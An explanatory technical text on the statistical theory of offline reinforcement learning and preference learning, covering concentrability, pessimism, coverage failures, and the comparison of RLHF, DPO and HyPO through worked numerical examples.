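The usual guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires all-policy concentrability, C, to be finite, which rules this out. A simple version of the argument shows where C is needed.

In any state, the learned policy loses at most the error for the best action plus the error for the action it takes, by the same three-bracket argument as for a learned reward. Its regret is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average of this sum over the states it visits.

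The error after the latest round is the regression error from step 3 of that round plus γ times the previous round's largest error over actions in the next state. Applying the same split to every earlier round leaves a discounted sum of regression errors at state-action pairs one step later, two steps later and so on, plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

The regression errors are small on average over the data. But the sum needs them to be small for a policy that follows the learned policy for a while and then keeps choosing the actions with the worst errors. Nobody can say in advance which policy that will be, so the proof bounds the density ratio for all of them, and converting each root-mean-square error from the data to the policy costs a factor of √C. If e is the largest root-mean-square regression error of any round,

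regret ≤ 2√C · e / (1 − γ)², once the remainder has vanished.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up losses over time, and the other from adding up errors over rounds. Chen and Jiang's theorem turns this into a number of records. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return if the number of records is at least a constant times

C · ln(N/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴),

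where N is the number of candidate functions. The error falls in proportion to 1/√n for n records, so halving it takes four times as much data. Chen and Jiang report that Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of closely related methods gave a rate of n to the power −1/4, which would take sixteen times as much, although that analysis also allowed infinitely many candidates.

These bounds are better for judging how the data requirement grows than for estimating its size. Chen and Jiang compute the density ratio separately for each time step, and a policy that never replaces the machine almost certainly leaves it worn at later steps. This makes C about 212 for the cautious crew's log. With a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about two billion records, before multiplying by the constant, for a problem with two states and two actions.

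The theorem also requires *completeness*, which means that for every function in the candidate set, the function that gives the resulting average target for each pair is in the set too. Without completeness, the method can fail even if the set contains the right answer. Suppose the set for the machine contains only the optimal value function and the function that is zero everywhere. Starting from zero, the targets are the immediate rewards, between −0.5 and 1. Zero is much closer to these than values of 4 or 5 are, so the method chooses zero every time. Removing the zero function would fix the problem. In ordinary prediction, adding a candidate can make fitting noisier, but it can't make the right answer unreachable in this way.

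As the tree of possible texts showed, C can be large even with the best data. Chen and Jiang prove that no method can avoid this problem. In their tree, every ending gives a reward of 1 half the time, except one that does so slightly more often. The number of samples needed to find that ending is proportional to the number of endings, even if the learner chooses its own data. They also describe a more favourable case, in which a robot sees endlessly varied camera images but each image depends only on which of 25 squares the robot occupies. With 4 actions, some data distribution achieves a C of 100, however many different images there are.

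### Pessimism

It seems unreasonable to require good data on bad actions. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, where the log mostly contains the good one. Finding a good policy should be easy, but C may be huge because it also has to account for policies that choose the bad action.

Pessimism avoids this by scoring each option by a low estimate of its reward instead of the average of its labels. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels, each 0 or 1, for actions A, B and C, whose true rewards are again 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. Only one label is for C, and it happens to be 1. For m labels, a standard 95% interval extends √(ln(2/0.05)/(2m)), or about 1.36/√m, on either side of the average.

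| Action | Labels | Average | Half-width | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.55 |
| B | 99 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 | −0.36 |

Picking the highest average selects C and loses 0.7, while picking the highest low estimate correctly selects B. A method that uses averages would wrongly select C in about 4% of logs of this size, since C is usually either absent or labeled 0.

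The guarantee follows from a short chain of inequalities. If all three intervals contain the true rewards, then

true(chosen) ≥ low(chosen) ≥ low(B) ≥ true(B) − 2 × half-width(B).

The middle inequality holds because the method picks the action with the highest low estimate. So the regret is at most 0.27, twice B's half-width, regardless of C's half-width. Scarce data on a bad action does no harm because it makes that action's low estimate lower.

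This is why single-policy concentrability is enough for a pessimistic method. An action with data share p has about pn labels among n records, and its single-policy concentrability is C\* = 1/p. With K actions, and intervals wide enough to hold all at once with probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most ε if

n ≥ 2 C\* ln(2K/δ) / ε².

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculated sample size is about 9,700 records using the best action's C\* of 10.1, compared with about 957,000 using the all-policy value of 1,000.

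When there are several steps, a pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from the target at every state-action pair, and the penalties accumulate along a policy's path. If every penalty exceeds the estimation error at its pair, the regret against any comparison policy is at most twice the discounted sum of penalties along that policy's own path. With penalties of the 1/√count kind, a finite table of S states and a comparison policy that always takes the same action in the same state, this leads to

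n ≥ 2 S C\* L / ((1 − γ)² ε²),

where L is a logarithm like the one above and ε is again a fraction of the largest possible return. For the machine, with C\* = 7.32, this gives about 1.5 million records. A full proof also has to deal with the next-state values coming from the same log as the targets, which can raise the number.

Che reports a 2021 theorem by Jin and colleagues that has the same structure for linear features. Its penalty is proportional to the square root of the quantity that came to 41 in the straight-line example, but with a covariance matrix that sums over the records instead of averaging over them. If every pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to roughly 1/√count. The theorem makes the strong assumption that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features.

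Deep learning methods rarely compute such intervals. According to Che, a common substitute is to train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates, which equals their average minus half the gap between them. The gap serves as only a rough measure of uncertainty, because networks with similar training can give similar wrong estimates. Another popular method, conservative Q-learning, lowers value estimates directly, and Che notes that it can lower them further than the theory allows for.

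Partial coverage is harder to work with when a policy must maximise reward while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. A common approach penalises harm and increases the penalty whenever the current policy exceeds the limit. Ko and colleagues explain that this requires an accurate estimate of harm for every policy the algorithm tries, including ones the log doesn't cover, which brings back something close to the all-policy requirement. Their method optimises density ratios instead and needs coverage of only an optimal policy. The number of records it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε², up to logarithms. However, the user must supply one set of functions that contains the right density ratio for that policy and another that contains the value function of every policy.

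### When the data does not cover the best policy

If the log contains no examples of action B, a pessimistic method picks A, and its guarantee compares A only with other actions in the log. Choosing A loses 0.2 relative to B, but this loss can't be detected from the log.

The chain of inequalities holds for every comparison policy, so the value of the policy a pessimistic method learns is at least that of the best policy the data covers, minus twice that policy's penalties. *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal under partial coverage as finding a policy no worse than the covered one.

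A learner can combine good decisions from different parts of a dataset into a policy that nobody followed. The cautious maintenance crew has a return of about −3.5, but its log includes some good machines that the crew kept and some worn ones that it replaced, so the log covers the best policy, which has a return of 5.34. Che puts the limit more strictly, writing that no algorithm can learn a policy that outperforms the behaviours in the dataset. That is too strong if "behaviours" means the policies that people followed to produce the data. But a learner can't establish the value of a decision that nobody made unless some assumption links that decision to others.

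Mao and colleagues also prove a limit on such assumptions. If the user's candidate functions are guaranteed to include the right value function and density ratio for only one particular policy, then no coverage assumption, however strong, ensures that a method can learn a better policy than that one.

### Why good coverage can still fail

Feature coverage is enough for ordinary prediction but not for decisions over many steps. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) gives an example in which the value of every policy is exactly linear in d known features. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d, the largest possible value when features have length at most 1. Yet any method needs a number of records proportional to (d/2)^H, where H is the number of steps, just to estimate the value of one policy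 to within a constant error.

The example works by leaving one special state out of the data at each step. With d = 8, each step also has four ordinary states, which the data covers evenly. The special state's features point halfway between those of the four ordinary states, so linearity makes its value twice theirs. One of the two actions in each ordinary state leads to the next step's special state. An ordinary state's value is therefore twice that of an ordinary state one step later, and over ten steps the values double ten times.

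The policy's return is either 0 or 1. The only informative records come from the last step, where the reward is +1 or −1 and averages either 0 or 1/1,024. Telling these two averages apart takes on the order of 1,024² records, or about a million. With 20 steps it would take about a trillion. Any error in the last step's estimated average reward doubles at each step back to the start, and the log has no records of the special states that could correct it.

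Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a similar problem for discounted tasks that go on indefinitely. The number of records required grows exponentially with the number of features. If the smallest eigenvalue is γ² times the best possible, which is 81% of it when γ is 0.9, even infinite data can be insufficient. In that case, every logged state has zero reward and features equal to γ times those of the next state. The equation "value now = γ × value next" then holds for any weights, so the records can't be used to tell which weights are right.

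Wang and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears under stronger assumptions, such as data that closely resembles the states the evaluated policy will reach, or a version of the completeness condition for that policy. The special states in their example have an infinite density ratio, so the example shows that feature coverage can be insufficient but leaves open whether bounded density ratios would be enough.

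### Over-coverage and whole trajectories

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) constructed problems with two actions and two candidate value functions, one of which is right for every policy. All-policy concentrability is at most 16, but the number of records any method needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

Only the first decision matters in these problems. Action 1 leads to a steady reward of about 3/8 per step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, and from there either to X, which pays 1 per step, or to Y, which pays nothing. The other intermediate states lead to Y or to a state called Z, and no policy can reach them. The log nevertheless includes all intermediate states equally often. There are two versions of the problem:

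| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged moves that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logged moves that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

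The totals are the same in both versions. The reward at Z differs between them and would tell them apart, but the log doesn't record it. The log can omit this reward without violating concentrability because no policy can reach Z. To distinguish the versions, a learner needs at least two records containing the same intermediate state, for example one in which action 2 leads to that state and one in which that state leads to X. With a million intermediate states, such repeats are unlikely until there are about a thousand records from them.

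Foster and colleagues call the cause *over-coverage*, meaning that the data includes states that no policy can reach. Che's example is a cleaning robot whose log includes times when someone put it on a shelf. The learner can't distinguish these irrelevant records from the rest.

The cube root grows slowly, so a thousand times as many states raises the bound only tenfold. But a realistic problem can have an enormous number of possible states, and a bound of 16 on concentrability doesn't limit that number. Completeness would restore the guarantee, but in this example the size of a complete set of candidates would have to be exponential in the number of states.

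The example depends on the log consisting of separate steps. If it contained *whole trajectories*, from the first decision to the final reward, the learner could count how often action 2 ends in X, which is a quarter of the time in version 1 and half the time in version 2. A few dozen trajectories would usually be enough to tell the versions apart. Trajectories that start where the task starts also never pass through an unreachable state.

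Drawing each separate step from a real trajectory is not enough. In a second construction by Foster and colleagues, every record is a step that some policy could have taken, but the data doesn't show which steps belong together. The log then contains disproportionately many records of states that are reachable but rarely visited. Any method needs a number of records that grows either as a power of the number of states or exponentially with concentrability or task length. The researchers left open whether whole trajectories would avoid the problem.

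Work since 2024 has answered much of this for linear values. Che describes a result by Tkachuk and colleagues for data made up of whole trajectories, where the data covers all policies and the value of every policy is linear in d features. For trajectories of H steps, a number of trajectories proportional to C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², up to logarithms, is enough, regardless of the number of states. Their method adds up logged rewards over several steps until it reaches a state where the features can represent the target. The result shows that the problem is solvable in principle, but with C = 16, H = 3, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula comes to about 230 billion trajectories, and Che describes the algorithm as computationally inefficient.

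Results for data that covers only one policy are mixed. According to Che, Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 that whole trajectories are not enough if the candidates need only include the value function of a single policy. In the same year, Golowich and Moitra gave an efficient method that works with separate steps, provided that the features are complete and rewards are deterministic and linear. Che knew of no result for the natural case in between, where the log has whole trajectories and covers one policy, and the features can express every policy's value. Che suspected that this combination would be enough.

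### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Narrow data is an obstacle in all these results, but Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it can also protect against errors in the reward. They replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They then used five offline methods to train policies on the altered data and evaluated those policies by the true reward.

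The experiments covered 15 datasets of simulated robots that walk, hop or run, and 15 tasks in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. They involved training about 16,000 policies. The comparisons were policies trained on the true rewards and policies trained by imitation, which copies the logged actions without using rewards.

On several datasets, the wrong rewards did little damage. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. Policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better than both the policy that collected the data and the imitation policy, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

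Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with how people collected the data. Recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so the data contains almost nothing about what happens after a fall. Suppose the possible rewards run from −1 to 1, γ is 0.9 and a pessimistic method gives unknown states the worst possible value, −10. If the negated reward is −0.5 for each step spent hopping, hopping forever is worth −5, while falling after one step is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.5. The robot therefore learns to stay upright even though the reward penalises every step. The true objective had influenced the data by affecting when people stopped recording.

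The theorem requires the data to cover the optimal policy and the method to be pessimistic enough. It also requires that any policy that stays within the data and scores well on the wrong reward scores well on the true one. Data from an optimal policy meets this last condition automatically, since the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally. In the experiments, all five methods reached expert level with wrong rewards on the expert datasets for two of the three moving robots.

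The protection disappeared when the data was more varied. Some datasets for the hopping and walking robots mix the behaviour of many policies, so a policy can stay within the data and still behave well or badly. Policies trained on these datasets with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. The running robot's recordings all have the same length, so a policy gets no guidance from avoiding an early end. On most of this robot's datasets, policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. On one that mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance fell as the rewards became more wrong.

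Robustness also depended on the method. The two provably pessimistic methods were the most robust on the hopping and walking robots, while conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on every walking dataset. In the robot-arm tasks, the two provably pessimistic methods usually matched or beat imitation despite wrong rewards, but imitation itself beat offline learning from the true reward in many of those tasks. All of these results come from simulated robots, and when training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transition of each fall from the hopping and walking data.

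These results make benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a high score may reflect how people collected the data more than how well the method used the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They divide the best achievable return by the gap between it and the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the lowest wrong-reward return is 80, the result is 5. A high number means the data alone nearly determines good behaviour.

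Li and colleagues also tested a deliberate use of the effect. On a benchmark for safe behaviour, they deleted every step that incurred a safety cost and ran the two provably pessimistic methods on the remaining data. In results they call preliminary, both methods performed comparably to the best specialised method for each task. Safety costs were generally low except in tasks that involve moving in a circle, where other methods also struggled.

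The same tendency to stay within the data can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that if staying within the data is associated with bad outcomes, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. In a hospital's log, for instance, the longest records may belong to patients who never recovered, and a method that treats discharge as leaving the data would learn to avoid discharging patients.

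## Learning from human preferences

Offline reinforcement learning usually assumes that each record includes a reward. People find it hard to score a language model's reply, but they can usually choose the better of two. Developers therefore show people a prompt with two replies, record which one they prefer, and infer rewards from the choices. This changes what the data has to cover, because a comparison only gives information about the difference between two rewards, not about either one alone.

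### Turning choices into rewards

The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each reply has a hidden reward r, and a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For actions A, B and C, with true rewards of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, people would prefer B to A 55% of the time and A to C 62% of the time. The model rules out circular preferences, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

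Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. These rewards maximise the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. If B beats A in 55 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(55/45), or 0.20, which is the true difference. Adding the same number to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of the rewards. This doesn't matter when the rewards are used only to choose among replies to the same prompt.

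Scarce data is more harmful here than with direct labels. Suppose C appears in only one comparison, against A, and wins. The best-fitting difference between their scores is then ln(1/0), which is infinite, so the fit raises C's score as far as the software allows. C wins such a comparison 38% of the time, whereas a single 0-or-1 label for C would be misleadingly high only 10% of the time.

### Covering pairs instead of replies

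If replies have no features in common, the comparisons must link them all, directly or through other replies, to rank them. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a reply from one pair with a reply from the other. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D fits the data equally well but can change which reply scores highest. More comparisons within the two pairs would not show which reply is best.

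Shared features relax this requirement. The covariance matrix that measures feature coverage uses the differences between the features of compared replies. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two replies whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the comparisons determine the second weight but not the first. A policy can still choose between the replies because it needs only the difference between their rewards, which the data cover, and not the reward of either reply on its own.

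Coverage in preference learning is therefore relative to a baseline. For this reason, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts the average reward of a fixed reference distribution. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines single-policy coverage along the same lines, using a ratio computed for each candidate reward function. The numerator is the error in the reward difference between the target policy's reply and the baseline policy's reply, averaged over replies from the two policies. The denominator is the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the compared pairs. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio over all candidates, or zero if every ratio is negative.

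When pairs are drawn at random from thin data, two uncommon replies are rarely compared with each other. If A, B and C make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of replies, only one pair in 500 includes C, and only about two in 10,000 compare C with B.

### A best-fitting reward model that stays wrong

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao constructed a case in which the expected loss from optimising the best-fitting reward model stays constant, however many comparisons people make. The case has four replies, whose rewards depend on two features. The true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second. One comparison is between replies 2 and 3, and all the others are between replies 1 and 2.

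With 10,000 comparisons, the fit looks like this if reply 2 happens to win its only comparison with reply 3:

| Reply | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Replies 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so thousands of comparisons between them determine its weight accurately. The first weight depends on one person's choice between replies 2 and 3. Reply 2's reward is lower by 1, but the person still prefers it with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When that happens, the fit makes the first weight as large as the example's limit on the overall size of the weights allows, which is about 1.36.

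Optimising the learned reward then picks reply 1, which loses 1.0 compared with reply 4, the best. If reply 3 wins instead, optimising almost always picks reply 4, and nothing is lost. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27 whether there are ten thousand comparisons or ten million, because only one comparison involves the first weight. Zhu and colleagues prove a looser lower bound of 0.1, assuming more than 500 comparisons.

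The pessimistic version scores each reply by the lowest reward it gets from any set of weights statistically compatible with the choices. The low estimates in the table use a 95% interval for the second weight and let the first go as low as the size limit permits. Reply 4 has the highest low estimate. The loss is at most twice the uncertainty about reply 4, by the same chain of inequalities as for A, B and C. That uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

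Reply 4 never appears in a comparison, but its features differ from reply 3's by (0, 1), just as reply 1's differ from reply 2's, so the data still covers it well through the shared feature.

For any such linear problem with d features, the pessimistic method's loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

coverage × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n)),

ignoring a small correction. Coverage here is the best policy's average features, minus a baseline, measured with the inverse of the covariance matrix. The quantity γ is easy to overlook and can dominate the bound. It equals 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D)), where D is the largest possible difference between two rewards. When one reply is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, and their choices barely show how much better it is. Raising D from 2 to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about five million.

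Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes that reward is linear in known, fixed features. For nonlinear reward models, they prove a bound with a term that does not shrink as the data grows, and they leave open how to remove it. They also note that their pessimistic method cannot be run directly on a neural network, and suggest that the usual practice of keeping the trained policy close to the original one has a similar effect.

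### Comparing whole trajectories

In a task with several steps, people often compare two complete trajectories instead of scoring each step. Good coverage of each step is then not enough. For example, suppose a task has two steps, with a choice of left or right at each. The log contains only left-then-right and right-then-left, equally often. Each choice makes up half the records at its step, so no policy has a per-step density ratio above 2, but the log contains no examples of left-then-left or right-then-right.

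Suppose every left earns 1 and every right earns 0. Both logged trajectories then have a total of 1, so people choose between them at random. The same happens if every right earns 1 and every left earns 0, but going left twice is best in the first case and worst in the second. A policy's expected returns in the two cases add up to 2, and the best return in each is 2, so any method falls at least 1 short of the best return in one of them. If the log listed the reward of each step, a few records would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

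*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves lower bounds of this kind, which hold even when the reward is a sum over individual steps. The natural replacement for per-step concentrability is per-trajectory concentrability, which compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. The paper shows that it can be exponentially larger than the per-step version. In the left–right example, the ratio for going left twice is infinite. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning offline from preferences is strictly harder than from rewards.

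A large trajectory ratio does not always prevent learning. Comparisons can still determine the effect of each step, even in a task so long that every trajectory is rare, if rewards add up over steps and each step's choice varies independently of the others. Zhu and colleagues handle such cases by summing the features along each trajectory before taking differences. In the two-trajectory log, the matrix built from these differences has a zero eigenvalue in the direction that separates left-left from right-right.

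The same issue arises for language models, because people usually compare whole replies instead of single tokens.

### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train a policy to maximise

average learned reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

The KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies y that the trained policy π produces, where π_ref is the reference policy. Computing it requires samples from π during training. If π can produce a reply that π_ref cannot, the KL term is infinite. The coefficient β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref.

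If the policy can take any form, the best solution has a simple formula:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the learned rewards are 0.6, 0.8 and the mistaken 1.0. With β = 0.1, the trained policy picks C 3% of the time, and the true reward rises from 0.62 to 0.67. With β = 0.05, it picks C 32% of the time and the true reward falls to 0.56.

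Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. This is the policy's *implicit reward*. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards appears, so the Z terms cancel, and developers can train the policy directly by maximising the sum of

log σ( β ln(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β ln(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ).

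DPO is ordinary supervised learning on the logged pairs. It needs no samples from the policy, so it takes much less compute than RLHF. Researchers at first described the two methods as equivalent in theory because they start from the same objective, but the equivalence holds only if DPO's implicit reward is right for every possible reply, including those that nobody compared.

### Three replies and an infinite penalty

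DPO and RLHF can give different results when the data omits a reply. Suppose the reference policy picks A 90% of the time, B 10% and C never, and that people have compared A with B so often that B's reward is known to be exactly 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when B is about 0.82 times as likely as A. A policy with 55% A and 45% B meets this condition, and so does one with 5.5% A, 4.5% B and 90% C. Both have the same DPO loss because C appears in no comparison. RLHF could not return the second policy, because its KL term is infinite when the reference policy never picks C.

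Even if DPO had learned a more accurate implicit reward here, rather than only a difference, that would not necessarily rule out C. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a counterexample that assumes more than comparisons can provide. It assumes that DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward itself, up to a mean squared error of ε over the reference policy's replies. There are three possible replies, of which the reference policy produces only two. The trained policy's implicit reward is too low by √ε on both, which satisfies the assumption but lowers their probabilities, so the remaining probability has to go to the third reply.

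In the A, B and C example, with ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the probabilities of A and B are each multiplied by e^(−0.1). The policy then produces A 49.7% of the time, B 40.8% and C 9.5%. Since the reference policy never produces C, the KL term is infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that fits the comparisons with a squared error. For IPO, the bad policies minimise the loss exactly, even with unlimited data.

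The value of minus infinity comes entirely from the KL term. The average true reward in this example falls only from 0.69 to 0.63, and that drop would shrink to zero as ε did. The policy with 90% C has a true reward of 0.16, but it satisfies only the weaker condition of getting the difference between A and B right.

Real language models also give almost every reply some positive probability, so the infinity is an idealisation, though not a very misleading one. If the reference policy gave C a probability of 10^(−100), which is possible for a long text, the KL term would be about 22. At β = 0.1, this would subtract 2.2 from the objective, more than twice the range of the reward.

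Song and colleagues also analyse a reply that is rare but possible under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces it with probability 1 in 10,000, and its implicit reward is too high by 10, while all other replies are scored correctly. The mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1 the mistake multiplies the reply's relative probability by e^100, so the trained policy produces almost nothing else.

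### Two coverage conditions and two bounds

Song and colleagues define *global coverage* as an upper bound C_glo on the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) that holds for every policy, prompt and reply. This is all-policy concentrability for single decisions, with data drawn from the reference policy. C_glo is therefore 1 divided by the smallest reference probability.

Their weaker condition, *KL-ball coverage*, applies only to policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below some limit. It requires a density ratio of at most C_KL for those policies. The bounds on the gap between the best objective and the trained policy's objective are then, up to a constant,

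DPO: C_glo × √ε and RLHF: C_KL × √ε,

where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit or learned reward on replies from the reference policy.

Both proofs follow the argument for regret from the first section. The KL terms cancel, which leaves the error in the reward difference between a reply from the best policy and one from the trained policy. In the data, both replies come from the reference policy. Switching to replies from the other two policies multiplies the mean squared error by at most the square of the coverage coefficient, so the root mean squared error grows by at most a factor of the coefficient. This argument only requires accurate reward differences, not the stronger assumption about absolute rewards.

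The RLHF bound also requires a limit on the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which follows from assuming that all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the RLHF objective, and the reference policy's KL term is zero. So β times the KL divergence is at most the gain in learned reward, which is at most 2R′. Without bounded rewards, a reward model could give an unseen reply an arbitrarily high score, and RLHF would fail on the same three-reply example.

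Song and colleagues regard bounded rewards as realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores. DPO's implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref), grows without bound as π_ref approaches zero. The difference between the two theorems therefore depends on the choice to bound the reward model's scores as well as on sampling from the policy.

A bounded reward can still be badly wrong. If learned rewards span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, the formula for the best policy limits its density ratio to e^10, or about 22,000. In the earlier example, overestimating the reward of the 1-in-10,000 reply by 1 would still raise its probability to 69% if all the others had the same true reward. C_KL is never larger than C_glo, but it can be very large because a limited KL divergence allows very high ratios on rare replies.

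This is also why Song and colleagues doubt that ordinary RLHF could work with data that covers only the best policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee under that coverage by using explicit pessimism, but Song and colleagues describe its method as computationally intractable. They conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to replace explicit pessimism. Zhu and colleagues were more hopeful about KL penalties, but their theorem guarantees results only for explicit pessimism.

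### Adding samples to DPO

Song and colleagues propose a fix based on this analysis, called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It trains on the logged comparisons with the DPO loss, and also samples replies from the current policy to estimate and penalise that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. These replies don't need labels or reward model scores.

HyPO was tested in 2024 on summarising Reddit posts, using two Pythia models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters), and on general chat, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

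| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B: win rate | 42.17% | 46.44% |
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B: KL | 44.90 | 27.07 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B: win rate | 44.39% | 50.50% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B: KL | 68.95 | 48.98 |
| Chat, Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Chat, Llama 3 8B: MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarisation results are averages over three training runs. For the larger Pythia model, the six-point gap in win rate is several times either method's standard deviation. When training continued for five passes over the data, DPO drifted further from the reference policy than HyPO did.

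The chat results are weaker evidence. HyPO's MT-Bench score was no better than the 8.10 Llama 3 scored before this training, so on that test HyPO mainly avoided the damage DPO did. The researchers trained only the model's last four layers. HyPO's chat training also included a penalty for long replies, so sampling was not the only difference from DPO.

Sampling also slows training. One pass of chat training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO. On summarisation, HyPO had a lower win rate than full RLHF with proximal policy optimisation, although both control the KL divergence with fresh samples. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage does not fully explain RLHF's advantage. They suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalise better to new replies.

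### When the policy cannot express the reward

Global coverage does not make DPO safe, although the DPO bound may suggest that it does. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes the policy worse even with full coverage and unlimited comparisons. Three replies have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy picks each a third of the time, so no density ratio exceeds 3.

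The policy has only one parameter, θ. It gives the first, second and third replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first reply's probability relative to the third also lowers the second's. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies. The first is better by 1, and DPO matches this difference by setting θ close to 1/β.

With β = 1, DPO lowers the best reply's share from 33% to 9% and the average true reward from 2.00 to 1.85. RLHF with accurate rewards and the same one-parameter policy would move θ in the opposite direction, to about −1, raising the best reply's share to 67% and the average reward to 2.42. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction if most comparisons had been between the first and second replies.

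DPO fits the true reward as closely as the policy's form allows, weighting each pair of responses by how often people compared it. When the policy's form can express the true reward, the weights make no difference with unlimited data. Otherwise, they determine which errors remain. Language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so Gopalan and colleagues expect that they typically can't express the true reward.

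The example is consistent with Song and colleagues' upper bound, which assumes that the implicit reward has a small error ε. Here DPO's implicit reward is 1 lower for the best reply than for the third, when it should be 2 higher, so ε is large and the bound guarantees little. Global coverage is sufficient only if the implicit reward is also accurate, and no amount of data can make it accurate if the policy's form rules that out.

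Gopalan and colleagues also question the three-reply counterexample because it is unclear whether DPO would ever return the policy in question. This does limit what the example proves. Song and colleagues show that a policy can be bad even when its implicit reward is accurate, but not that training leads to such a policy. Still, the policies with 0% and 90% C have equal losses, so DPO's loss does not penalize the bad one more, and the policy it returns depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

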